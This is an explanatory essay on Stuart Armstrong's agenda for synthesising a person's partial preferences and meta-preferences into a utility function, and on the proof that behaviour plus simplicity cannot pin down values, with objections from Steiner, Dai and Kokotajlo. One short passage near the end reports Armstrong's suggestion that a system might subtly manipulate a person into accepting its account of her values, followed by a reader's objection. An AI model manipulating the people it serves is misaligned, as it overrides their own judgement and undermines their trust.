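Armstrong starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons that someone makes in a mental model by varying one thing and holding the rest fixed. Examples are wishing to be rich rather than poor, and not wanting to go down an alley for fear of being mugged. Each comparison is weighted by how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong looks inside mental models because he and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone cannot establish what someone values. Counting these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about a person's values that no observation of behaviour can supply.

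People have only a few partial preferences in mind at any moment, so the system has to ask about the rest. But asking about a preference can create it. Armstrong therefore relies on "one-step hypotheticals", questions that need no long description and don't put the person in an unusual state of mind. Even then, one answer may combine several preferences. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of whether people should go into a French cathedral to save a medieval relic, at a 10 per cent risk of ten deaths. The reasoning covers the relic's history, the millions who might appreciate it in future, the wishes of religious people, and a warning against favouring the status quo. The system would have to separate these considerations before weighing them.

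Armstrong's next step is to group similar preferences, because a synthesis could agree with every partial preference and still be "utterly useless". The list of 40 verdicts has this defect. Armstrong suggests using clustering algorithms to group preferences that involve closely related concepts. But some preferences, such as the one about the Christmas goose, fit more than one group. Meta-preferences can help by supplying labels. Someone who wants to be free of bias has some idea of what a bias is, and if this wish has enough weight, the system can sort her other preferences by whether they fit that idea. Similarly, if the woman thinks of giving in to her parents as cowardice, her three family meals belong with the other occasions when she was a coward. The resulting groups need not be the ones that give the shortest description.

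The system then generalises each group into a preference that ranks every possible world, but only in the respect that the group concerns. A fear of being mugged might become an aversion to pain, violence and theft wherever they occur. Some concepts don't extend that far. Many people like "natural" products, for example, but it may be hard to say what counts as natural in a very different world. Armstrong points out that people associate the word with health, tradition and a lack of pollution. These are easier to recognise in new settings, so the system can generalise those associations instead. He wants the method to regularise this step by penalising complicated fits to the data, whatever the person thinks of simplicity.

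Finally, the system puts the generalised preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. Armstrong expects this to produce compromises, because two preferences rarely conflict in every respect. An altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games. Preferences about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, get less weight because familiar concepts may break down there. Armstrong wants the result to be a utility function, although he does not think that people have one, because utility functions tend to stay stable when an agent modifies itself and are easier to carry over to new situations.

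Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights. Suppose, using invented weights throughout, that avoiding animal suffering counts 0.5 towards declining the veal at the wedding, and eating what the family serves counts 0.7 towards accepting it. Without any meta-preferences, the assistant orders the veal. If the woman wishes she had the nerve to refuse such meals, and this wish takes 0.3 off the weight of the family preference, the assistant orders the vegetarian dish. If the wish is weak and takes off only 0.1, the assistant still orders the veal. Armstrong stresses that a meta-preference need not overrule a strong preference just because it is at a higher level. The woman's meta-preference is also direct evidence of whether the family meals were lapses, which the 40 verdicts did not provide.

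### Problems with adding

Armstrong later found that adding up partial preferences does not always work. *Toy model piece #5* shows this with five preferences, but three are enough. Suppose the woman's brother prefers cake to goose, goose to lamb, and lamb to chicken, all equally strongly. Each preference gives 1 to the better option and −1 to the worse one. The totals are 1 for cake, 0 for goose, 0 for lamb and −1 for chicken, so goose and lamb tie even though he prefers goose. Asking him about the other three pairs would break the tie, but then the utility function depends on which questions the system happened to ask. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the whole procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and the exercise led Armstrong to suspect that there is a cleaner way to combine them.

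Generalising one preference at a time can also give worlds the wrong utilities relative to each other. In an early version, which Armstrong has since replaced, a partial preference arranges worlds in ordered chains. In a chain of n + 1 worlds, numbered from 0 (worst) to n (best), world k gets a utility of 2k − n. A reader asked about someone with two preferences. When everyone's basic needs are met, she prefers more social connection to less, and when she lives in extreme poverty, she prefers a country with a good safety net. With two worlds in each chain, poverty with a safety net scores 1, while prosperity with little social connection scores −1. This method would rank the first above the second unless another partial preference compared poverty with prosperity.

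A weighted sum also assumes that a large enough gain in one value can make up for a loss in any other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that utility functions leave out the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on a common scale. Armstrong partly accounts for the fact that people would reject some trade-offs. He thinks that preferences about one's own identity are more fragile than preferences about the world, and suggests combining the identity preferences with a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest score. For example, a life that scores 9 for honesty and 2 for loyalty beats one that scores 5 for both if we add the scores, but loses if we take the minimum. A smooth minimum still puts honesty and loyalty on one scale, so it does not fully answer the objection.

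### Bacon, slimness and endorsements

Armstrong had worked out a more explicit method in 2018, in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. His example is someone who likes bacon but wants to keep slim. There is one reward for bacon, R_b, and another for slimness, R_s. Each value v that the person accepts has a weight w(v) and gives each reward R an endorsement e(v, R), which is positive for approval and negative for disapproval. The system maximises

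Σ_R max(0, Σ_v w(v)·e(v, R)) · R.

Suppose that "I like eating bacon" has a weight of 0.5 and "I want to keep slim" has a weight of 0.7, and that each has an endorsement of 1 for its own reward. Eating bacon every day gives a bacon reward R_b of 1 and a slimness reward R_s of 0, and never eating it gives the reverse. Eating it only at weekends gives R_b = 0.6 and R_s = 0.8. The table shows the total for each policy and how it changes if the person also accepts "I'm not worried about my weight", which has an endorsement of −1 for slimness.

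| Weight of "I'm not worried about my weight" | Bacon every day | Bacon at weekends | No bacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The zero in the formula matters in the last row. Without it, slimness would have a weight of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and the system would try to make the person fat. Someone who doesn't worry about his weight doesn't want that. Armstrong's formula therefore lets disapproval cancel a reward but not reverse it.

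The method must also handle questions the person has never considered. Suppose he could have liposuction at no cost and so get the full rewards for both bacon and slimness, a total of 1.2. If the description he hears begins "lazy people can cheat by...", he will oppose it, and avoiding it will have a weight of, say, 0.6. If it begins "efficient people can optimise by...", he will have no objection. Armstrong would average the weight over possible futures in which the person forms an opinion without undue influence from the AI system. Keeping to weekend bacon without liposuction scores 0.86 plus this average, so the system recommends it if the average is above 0.34. If the two descriptions are equally likely, the average is 0.30 and the system recommends liposuction. If the first description has a 60 per cent chance, the average is 0.36 and the system recommends against it. The choice of futures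 can therefore change the recommendation, and Armstrong acknowledges that defining the acceptable ones is a critical problem he has yet to solve.

Hypothetical futures can also reveal a more general preference behind a particular one. Most people who want to be slim want the health, happiness or status they expect it to bring. The system can test this by considering cases in which the person becomes slim without getting any of these, or gets them without becoming slim. If only the second kind of case satisfies him, the system transfers the weight it gave to his preference for slimness to his preference for what he hoped slimness would bring. It adopts the more general preference because of how he would react, so it would do so even if that preference took more bits to describe.

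### When a wish for simplicity applies to itself

Values can endorse or oppose other values as well as rewards. "All human enhancements are fine" counts against an objection to liposuction, and "short-term values are less important" counts against many pleasures. This creates loops when a value applies to itself. In Armstrong's examples, "I want a simple moral system" could reinforce itself because it is simple, and "I want complexity in my values" could undermine itself because it is simple too.

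Suppose the wish for a simple system starts with a weight of 0.4 and adds half its current weight to the starting weight of every simple preference. If it is itself a simple preference, its weight rises to 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.75, and approaches 0.8. If it adds its whole weight instead of half, its weight grows by 0.4 at every step without limit. Now suppose the wish for complexity is also a simple preference, starts at 0.4, and subtracts twice its current weight from the starting weight of every simple preference, with a minimum of zero. Its weight falls to 0, so it subtracts nothing and returns to 0.4, and it keeps alternating between these two values.

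The 2018 method removes loops by putting the values in order, letting each one affect only those after it, and averaging the results over all possible orders. For example, suppose "my values should be simple" has a weight of 0.6, "my values should stay as varied as they are" has a weight of 0.5, and each fully opposes the other. If simplicity goes first, it keeps 0.6 and reduces variety to 0. If variety goes first, it keeps 0.5 and reduces simplicity to 0.1. The averages are 0.35 for simplicity and 0.25 for variety. The 2019 agenda instead arranges meta-preferences in levels, and each can refer only to preferences on lower levels. Armstrong leaves contradictory self-referential preferences as an unsolved problem.

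The agenda also takes into account people's preferences about the synthesis itself. Philosophers, for example, might want higher-level meta-preferences to count for more. The system first combines these preferences by the standard method, then uses the result to modify how it combines everything else. Because it always starts from the standard method, contradictions in a person's views on method cannot stall the process.

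At this point, a wish for simple preferences to get extra weight is acceptable because it changes how the system combines preferences, but a wish for the final utility function to be simple is not, because it concerns the outcome. Suppose the woman cares about animal suffering with a weight of 0.8, family meals with 0.6 and the candle on her father's birthday with 0.3. If simple preferences get extra weight, the weight on animal suffering might rise to 1, but the candle stays at 0.3 and the assistant will still buy one. If a simpler utility function gets a bonus of 0.4, the system can gain by deleting the preference for the candle, since this loses at most 0.3.

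Some people strongly want simplicity of the second kind. According to Armstrong, some total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, strongly prefer the pure theory to a mixture with 0.01 per cent of something else. For them, giving even a tiny weight to a second value would lose the whole bonus. The agenda gives these people part of what they want, because their strong philosophical meta-preferences will shift the weights towards a more idealised result. But if someone sincerely wants her values as a whole to be simple and the system honours this only through the weights, the designers have put their judgement above hers. Armstrong accepts that some overriding may be inevitable, and asks designers to be aware when they are doing it.

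### Adequate rather than elegant

Armstrong thinks people have tried to resolve human values too elegantly. Some end up with a complete theory that ignores most of what people care about, and others analyse a tiny part of the problem in great depth, as in the many papers on trolley problems. He aims instead for an adequate result, meaning one that would not be a disaster by the person's current values and in which any strong value or meta-value has a strong influence unless it conflicts with her other values. In the agenda, he warns that the search for elegance could be dangerous if it means sacrificing genuine preferences.

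The woman's candle matters on one day a year and has little to do with her other preferences, so a simpler account of her values would leave it out. Keeping it by mistake would waste one candle a year, but deleting it by mistake would take away something she cares about, and nobody could see the loss from the system's account of her values. Armstrong also cites an argument that inconsistent preferences don't do people much harm. If this is right, a system can reasonably fit the details of someone's preferences more closely than a statistician would advise.

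However, the test for adequacy relies on the same values that the system is meant to work out. Armstrong raises this problem himself, asking how a synthesis of someone's true preferences could be a disaster when there is nothing else to judge it by. He answers that some of our standards don't fit the format of partial preferences. For example, people may fear a world that looks attractive in every way they can check but is terrible in some way they can't. He would keep a few of these standards outside the synthesis and check the result against them.

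### Choosing the weights by complexity

An older proposal uses simplicity to set the weights themselves. In the essay *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people have many separate values and that nobody should expect to compress them into a simple utility function. One reader accepted this as a description of people but replied that Kolmogorov complexity could still help decide what people should value. The reader argued that people can reprogram their values to some extent, so each person's admissible utility functions are the moral systems that person could bring themselves to believe, and Occam's razor would pick the simplest of these.

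The commenter gave a model of how this might work. A person has several competing desires, each with its own utility function U_i, and can change the weights that combine them into

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_kU_k,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The right weights are the ones that make K(U) as small as possible.

This gives a bad result for the woman. Suppose her preference about family meals takes 12 bits to describe, the one about the candle 15, and the one about animal suffering 20. If the three have nothing in common, combining them takes about 47 bits, plus the bits needed to state the weights. Putting all the weight on family meals takes only about 12. The simplest utility function therefore leaves out the candle and the animals, and an assistant that used it would have no reason to refuse veal in a restaurant. If one of her desires were a whim that took five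 bits to describe, the simplest function would include only that whim.

A mixture of value systems can occasionally be simpler than its parts. Suppose one of a person's value systems is S + N and another is S − N, where S is simple and N is an intricate bias. Giving each a weight of one half cancels the biases and leaves only S. This is perhaps the case where the proposal is most attractive, since the result resembles what a person might reach by thinking her way past two opposite prejudices. But biases seldom cancel exactly, and even S would rank below any simpler desire she has.

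The proposal therefore needs a restriction on the weights. Suppose each of the three desires must get at least 0.1. No desire disappears, but the descriptions now differ in length almost entirely because of the bits needed to state the weights. "One third each" is short, but 0.41, 0.34 and 0.25 take about 13 bits, since two of the numbers are free and each has about a hundred possible values. The criterion will tend to choose equal weights, or other round numbers, however much more she cares about animals than about candles. We could instead add the number of bits needed to correct the rule's mistakes about her 40 verdicts. This would restore the weight on animals, but the result would be a two-part code that describes what she already values, and the commenter wanted a way to choose what she should value.

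The commenter requires that the woman be able to believe the resulting moral system, and she presumably could not believe that nothing matters except family meals. Her beliefs about which values are acceptable, which include her meta-preferences, therefore mostly determine the result, and simplicity is used only to choose among the systems those beliefs allow.

In another comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the same wish for simpler values comes from the person who holds them. This reader recommended trying to compress one's own morality into as few explicit values as possible, then studying where the compressed version fails to describe the real one. Often, though not always, the reader concluded that the real morality should change. Armstrong's synthesis could give weight to this wish, but there would be no reason to simplify the values of somebody who had tried the same exercise and decided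 that her compressed morality was missing something.

### Generators and patches

People can have preferences about their meta-preferences. The AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner gives the example of someone who keeps watching random videos but does not want this to count as one of his real preferences. This person may have a view about that attitude, a view about that view, and so on. No system can represent infinitely many levels, and Steiner describes two ways to deal with this.

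One way to handle preferences about preferences is to treat each level as a generator of the level below, so that a person's meta-preferences produce her preferences roughly as a principle produces verdicts. Because the same mind computes every level, the system can look for a fixed point, a set of values that would approve of itself when applied to itself. The other way, which Steiner prefers, is to start from the preferences themselves and use the higher levels to correct them. He hopes the corrections will shrink quickly.

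The woman's family preference has a weight of 0.7. If she wishes it were weaker, this might subtract 0.3, leaving 0.4. On reflection she may think she is being too hard on herself, which raises the weight to 0.46, and a further doubt lowers it to 0.448. With ever smaller corrections, it settles at 0.45. After the first correction, the weight stays below the 0.5 for avoiding animal suffering, so the system could stop there and still order the right dish. But if each correction were as large as the one before, the weight would alternate between 0.4 and 0.7, and the choice of dish would depend on when the system stopped.

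The two treatments also group verdicts differently. If meta-preferences are generators, verdicts belong together when the same meta-preference produces them. This favours short descriptions, since a few generators can stand for a long list of verdicts, but a verdict that no generator produces, such as the one about the candle, may look like a mistake. If meta-preferences are patches, the system can first group the verdicts by similarity and then use the patches to split, relabel or reweight the groups. The resulting description is longer, but it keeps the verdict about the candle unless she has a meta-preference against it. Armstrong's agenda mostly uses meta-preferences as patches, though one that supplies the labels for grouping is closer to a generator.

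Steiner suggests that a system might make the patches using concepts it has already learned. When asked what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be, it could activate a general idea of self-improvement without simulating anyone's reflection. People do something similar when they imagine what a better person would do. Minor inconsistencies would then have little effect, but strongly conflicting wishes might cancel out. The woman could end up with an average idea of self-improvement instead of her own.

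Either treatment requires a way to recognise meta-preferences. In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner discusses three things we might mean by saying that a smoker wants to quit: that the smoker would take a pill that stopped him from smoking, that he has certain feelings about smoking and talks about it in certain ways, or that he would edit the code of a powerful AI system so that it didn't count smoking among his real preferences. Steiner thinks these share a pattern but no essence. A smoker could fit one meaning but not another, for instance if he complained about the habit every day but would refuse the pill. A system that measured his meta-preference by what he said would give less weight to his preference for smoking, while one that measured it by what he would do might not.

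Many meta-preferences are also conditional. *Conditional meta-preferences* gives the example of wanting to give up a cause if pursuing it leads to disaster. Such conditions make it harder to treat a meta-preference as a fixed correction to a weight. Under the agenda, conditional meta-preferences count only if a small amount of information could settle the condition without much risk of manipulation. Otherwise, if someone wanted to believe any long theory that sounded convincing, her values would depend on whichever theory the system presented to her.

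### Objections to the agenda

Steiner sympathises with the agenda but thinks it contains too many hand-designed parts. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, he compares it to early work on image recognition, in which researchers wrote features and rules that people could understand. Larger models with more computing power and fewer hand-made features eventually did much better. He also suspects that most of the difficulty is hidden in eliciting partial preferences, since the system must recover the mental model behind an answer as well as the answer itself.

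Armstrong defends building in some structure because the person's meta-preferences can later revise it. He compares his design to giving an AI system a racing car with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor and letting it finish the job, even if it changes nearly everything. He tries to build in only the distinctions that seem too important to leave to the process, such as the one between preferences and meta-preferences. Later revision does not help much if the elicitation fails, because the process would then revise the design using the wrong meta-preferences.

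Steiner also doubts that people's meta-preferences should have so much influence. People often say things about how to reason about values that would be disastrous if a system acted on them, so he trusts the result less with each added level of meta-preferences. One reader replied that a system could work out every reasonable way to generalise a person's values, find cases where these give different answers, and ask the person about those. Steiner answered that people's judgements become less reliable in unfamiliar cases, and that a system that asks only about what it finds most uncertain may drift towards questions nobody can answer well.

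He is also concerned about the language in which the system groups preferences. An AI system trained only to predict may describe people at a level of detail where ordinary human concepts no longer appear. It might then conclude that Steiner wants to emit carbon dioxide, because he regularly does. He suggests that a model of human values may need its own vocabulary, in which human concepts are simple, even if its predictions are worse. The level of description also affects how a preference generalises. "I want to stay healthy" and a detailed specification of healthy organs lead to much the same choices today, but only the first would allow someone to replace the organs with better machines.

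Steiner also argues that the utility function exists only in the system's model of a person. Once we have chosen a model and a procedure, there are no "actual preferences" left to check the result against, and the aim should be to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong largely agreed, and said this was one reason he wrote of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one. He preferred to say that people lack consistent preferences and that the system looks for a good approximation to their inconsistent ones. If Steiner is right, we need a reason to choose a shorter description other than its being closer to a hidden truth about what someone values, such as that it predicts her well or that she wants her values to be simple.

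Armstrong had written that standard machine learning seemed up to the generalising step. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that he values positive conscious experiences but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one, so he has no idea how to extend this preference to every possible world. People seem to extend such concepts by doing philosophy, and nobody understands that process well enough to teach it to a machine. Armstrong agreed that machine learning was not up to the task yet, but he placed the difficulty earlier in the procedure, in working out what a person's concepts refer to. Regularisation does not solve the problem at either step, because the simplest of several theories about which systems are conscious might count a thermostat or leave out an octopus.

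Dai also objected that the agenda assumes there are no moral truths independent of what people want. If such truths exist, letting everyone's meta-preferences shape their own final values could lead to a terrible outcome, since many people have bad meta-preferences. Armstrong answered that in those cases he would give more weight to the preferences than to the meta-preferences, and that he was working on the problem of people who are ignorant but confident. He also said he would defer to a moral theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it, though he thought this very unlikely.

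Dai was less worried about applying the scheme to a careful philosopher such as William MacAskill. But he pointed out that MacAskill wants to work out his values by doing philosophy, so a system that extracted his meta-preferences correctly would have to learn how to do philosophy. Armstrong replied that the system could in principle simulate MacAskill until he was satisfied with his method. He thought it would more probably produce a result MacAskill could see the point of, but with ad hoc features and less coherence than he would like. Armstrong considers this adequate. Dai worries that such a result would become permanent before anyone has found a better way to do philosophy.

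Armstrong notes that if a system tells someone what she really prefers, she is likely to reject the result on principle because a machine produced it, and that this reaction is itself a preference about the synthesis. He suggests involving her in the construction, for instance by letting her refine a first version. He also suggests that designers who are confident the result is safe might want the system to subtly manipulate her into accepting it. A reader asked why the system shouldn't let her change the utility function instead, since she might learn from her mistakes and would trust the system less if she discovered the manipulation. If she wants her values to stay her own, she has a meta-preference against being manipulated into them, which should count under the agenda's own method.

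## Why the simplest account of behaviour can give the wrong values

The proof that led Armstrong to look inside people's mental models holds even if a learner chooses the shortest explanation of their behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe behaviour as a policy, π, which gives the woman's action in every possible situation. A planner p turns a reward function R into a policy, and the pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they assume that the learner is given all of π. It could then predict what she will eat at her brother's wedding and what she will say if someone asks about it. It only has to divide π into her values and her way of acting on them.

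### Every reward function fits

For any policy π and any reward function R, we can define a planner p that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so the pair (p, R) is compatible with π, which completes the proof. A reward function that favours as much animal suffering as possible is therefore compatible with everything the woman does. If we fix the planner instead, every policy it can produce is compatible with at least one reward function.

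Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder because new tests can reduce them. For example, closing the main road to cars would help show whether the cyclist cares about scenery or traffic. But a learner that knows π already knows what the woman would do in every such test, so it would learn nothing from running them.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs, which reproduce a person's behaviour exactly but don't sensibly describe what the person values. To see how they work, suppose the woman only ever chooses whether to eat meat, either in a restaurant or at her parents' table. Her policy is to decline it in the restaurant and eat it at her parents' table.

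| Pair | Rewards in the restaurant | Rewards at her parents' table | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Decline 0, eat 0 | Decline 0, eat 0 | Follows π and ignores the rewards |
| (p_g, R_π) | Decline 1, eat 0 | Decline 0, eat 1 | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Decline −1, eat 0 | Decline 0, eat −1 | Takes the lowest immediate reward |

All three pairs produce the same policy, but an assistant would act very differently depending on which reward function it maximised. With the first, every outcome is equally good, so it could order anything. With the second, it would help her do what she would have done anyway, even if the meals at her parents' table are lapses. With the third, it would order her veal in restaurants and keep the goose from her at Christmas.

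In an example this small, R_π could plausibly describe the values of someone who likes eating with her family. Over a whole life, it looks much stranger because it also rewards her for every wrong number she dials and every appointment she forgets.

The potential cost of choosing the wrong reward function is large. If V(π, R) is the expected total reward from following policy π, and V*(R) is the most that any policy can achieve, then the regret is

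Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

For any policy an AI system might follow, some reward function makes the policy's regret at least half of the largest regret possible. This is because the policy's regrets under a reward function R and its negative −R add up to V*(R) + V*(−R), which is the gap between the best and worst policies under R. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half of this gap, and we can choose R so that the gap equals the largest possible regret.

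For example, suppose an assistant has to decide whether to order the goose, and the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Whichever it chooses, the result could be 2 worse than the right decision. If it tosses a coin, the result is on average 1 worse, whichever decision is right, and no other rule guarantees a smaller average loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. A reviewer of their submission therefore thought the bound was not very new and that they should emphasize their result about simplicity more. The bound is for the worst case, where no reward function can be ruled out. A learner with good reason to think some reward functions very unlikely could do better, and the simplicity prior is an obvious way to assign those probabilities.

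### How short the degenerate pairs are

Given any compatible pair, a short program can apply p to R and output π. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for π. In the other direction, given a program for π, a few more instructions turn it into any of the degenerate pairs. If the first step takes a bits and the second takes b bits, then for every compatible pair (p, R)

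K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy has a million bits, a is 50 and b is 100. Then every compatible pair takes at least 999,950 bits, and the pair in which she values nothing takes at most 1,000,100. A sensible account of her may be much shorter than a list of her actions, but it can be at most 150 bits shorter than this degenerate pair.

The argument depends on a and b being small. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if turning a compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its own negative, never adds more than c bits. This involves steps such as finding the largest number in a list or putting a minus sign in front of a function, which are short in ordinary programming languages. But Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how low c has to be.

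The negative of a sensible pair is a separate problem. If −p is the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R, then applying −p to −R gives p(R), which is π again. Armstrong notes in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that this change adds only two minus signs. Suppose the sensible account is that the woman wants animals not to suffer and usually acts accordingly, but gives in at her parents' table. In the negative account, she wants animals to suffer and usually acts against that wish, except at her parents' table. Negating the pair again restores the original, so neither account can be more than c bits longer than the other.

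These results make the degenerate pairs and the negative pair close competitors, but the sensible pair could still be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is probably much longer, because it determines how far the person falls short of her own values in every situation. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to give the size of this effect for each person and product, and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs have almost nothing to record, because the first two involve no mistakes and in the third the person loses exactly one point at every step.

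They also argue that judgements about rationality depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about the rational answer in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. In one experiment on the paradox, some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. If a sensible pair depends on such judgements, the policy alone does not determine it, and specifying the judgements takes extra bits. Finally, they argue that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive values from behaviour without finding one.

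| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function is compatible with every policy | Proved |
| Every policy risks at least half the maximal regret | Proved, if every reward function is possible |
| The degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair | Proved for a c-reasonable language |
| (−p, −R) is within c bits of (p, R) | Proved for a c-reasonable language |
| A small c holds in any reasonable language | Plausible, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition |
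| A sensible pair is much longer than the shortest | Conjectured |

The reviewer who questioned the regret bound also called the complexity of people's biases a strong assumption and asked how large the constants were. Armstrong and Mindermann's reply persuaded the reviewer about the assumption. The published argument for it is still mostly qualitative, and they explain that formally defining a sensible pair would probably already solve the problem.

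Other ways of measuring simplicity seem to have the same weakness. Penalising only the length of the reward function favours (p_π, 0), whose reward function is about as short as possible. Penalising only the length of the planner favours the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be about equally long would still allow a degenerate pair whose planner ignores rewards in half of all situations and whose reward function rewards whatever the person does in the other half. Penalising running time doesn't help either, because (p_π, 0) runs about as fast as the policy itself. According to an editor's note to Armstrong's post, the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, so it is suggestive but not conclusive for other penalties, such as those used in machine learning.

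### Whether the shortest program contains her values

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the conjecture has little support. A sensible pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the policy, because human behaviour is complex too. It can also contain more information than the policy without being longer. For example, a short program for the first million digits of pi also determines the next million. Physicists also lack a complete theory that fits all their data, but few people conclude that simplicity is the wrong guide in physics.

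Kokotajlo's alternative is that the intended pair happens to be the shortest way to generate the policy. This is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove. The planner that ignores rewards has to contain some program for π. If the shortest such program applies a sensible planner to sensible values, the degenerate pair contains the sensible pair plus instructions to discard the reward. A search through the pairs in order of length would then find the sensible one first.

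The dispute turns on what it costs to state her biases once we have the shortest program for her behaviour. Let b stand for the complete record of her biases. A sensible pair determines both π and b, so up to a constant

K(p, R) ≥ K(π) + K(b | π*),

where π* is the shortest program for π and the last term is the number of extra bits needed to get b from it. If π* already runs through the sensible pair, the extra cost is close to zero. If π* works in some other way, the cost could be very large. In the comments on Kokotajlo's reply, Armstrong agreed that a simple route from the policy to the biases was possible, but thought the failure to find one was evidence against it. Kokotajlo thought that assuming a large extra cost begged the question.

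We don't know what the shortest program for a person's behaviour looks like, but there are reasons to doubt that it separates values from planning. It might instead describe how a brain grows and learns, with habits, emotions and reasoning mixed together. One commenter said he would be astonished if humans had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour. Armstrong regards the division as a way of treating someone as an agent, not necessarily as a natural fact about her. Kokotajlo himself suspected that simplicity was insufficient. He expected a better theory of the mind to have many components, leaving people to debate which ones an AI system should serve and which it should improve on.

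Kokotajlo also argued that the proof would apply equally well to physics. A theory of the universe consists of initial conditions and laws that together produce the sequence of events E. We could start with a void and a single law, "E happens", or put all of E into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Both theories are only slightly longer than the shortest one, but physicists easily reject them.

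Armstrong answered that physicists mainly want to predict what happens, which corresponds to finding π, whereas a value learner still has to divide π after it can predict everything. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he imagines a theory in which invisible angels push particles exactly as general relativity requires. This theory makes the same predictions as Einstein's, so using it instead would make no difference to a physicist's predictions. But two accounts of a person's values that make the same predictions can lead an AI system to do completely different things. A reader gives the example of a man who drinks coffee and doesn't take heroin. He may really want less coffee but be unable to wake up without it. Or he may want heroin, since he would enjoy it if he tried it, and be making a mistake by avoiding it. Both accounts can fit all his behaviour.

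Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, for instance if somebody had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. Under the law "E happens", nothing would have changed, so the way a theory divides into laws and conditions can matter in physics too. Another commenter pointed out that the evidence is different in the two cases. The same laws apply at every moment, so the history of the universe contains a huge number of examples of their effects, but we see only one policy from each person and never see the same planner applied to a different reward function.

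*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, a 2026 paper on decisions under partial knowledge, questions whether simplicity has any evident relevance to policy choices, even if scientists find it useful. A shorter theory may be more convenient to work with, but that is no reason to expect good results from acting on it when a longer one fits equally well.

### What a few bits are worth

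If Kokotajlo's alternative is correct and the intended pair is the shortest, the degenerate pairs are longer only by the instructions added to it. Armstrong and Mindermann count two pairs as comparable if they differ by no more than c bits, but such pairs can differ greatly in probability. Under the simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a pair that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times as likely. The intended pair could therefore be much more probable than the degenerate pairs they count as comparable to it.

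Another programming language could reverse a lead of this size, and no further evidence would correct it, because both pairs predict π exactly. A million-to-one conclusion about the woman's values could therefore depend entirely on which language the designers picked.

The sensible pair may also have many competitors. If 1,000 other pairs are each ten bits longer, together they are about as probable as it is. Some will be harmless rewrites with the same reward function. But a sensible planner with one convenient bias added or removed might also be only a few bits longer, and using it could mean classifying something the person values as a mistake.

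The negative pair behaves in a peculiar way if the system weighs all the candidates instead of keeping the shortest. Suppose it gives R a probability of q and −R the remaining 1 − q. Its expected reward is then

q·R − (1 − q)·R = (2q − 1)·R.

If q is 0.51, this is 0.02·R, which ranks every option exactly as R does. At 0.5 all options score the same, and at 0.49 the ranking reverses, so the assistant would pursue the opposite of what the woman wants. With only two pairs to compare, the sensible one needs only a tiny lead. It would probably have one, because the two minus signs in the other pair add a little length in any familiar language, but such a small difference seems a poor thing to depend on.

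Kokotajlo mentioned a stranger possibility, in which intelligent beings somewhere in a simple simulated universe write down a person's policy, and a short program runs the universe until it finds the text. Such a program might be shorter than any account of the person's mind. He thought a prior that also penalises running time might deal with this, but he wasn't sure it would be enough.

Despite these problems, simplicity seems to help when all the candidate descriptions are already sensible. Kokotajlo considers a man who says he cares about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and gives to ineffective causes. We could say that he wants to help the poor and add a separate excuse for each fact, or we could say that he wants people to think he cares. Most of us would find the second account more convincing, partly because it needs fewer excuses. But before comparing the lengths of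 the two accounts, we would already have ruled out the possibility that he is indifferent to everything.

### Choosing the assumptions

People infer one another's preferences and often agree about them, even though the proof applies to people as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation alone. These normative assumptions concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, we assume that someone who drops a cup did not want to break it, and that someone who has just escaped from a fire wanted to live.

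Replying to Kokotajlo, Armstrong suggests that the sensible pair looks simple to us because we already have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. Someone without one would find it very complicated. We could therefore use a language in which ordinary human explanations are short, perhaps one based on a language model's concepts. But that language would contain the normative assumptions, and the length of a description would measure how well it fitted them.

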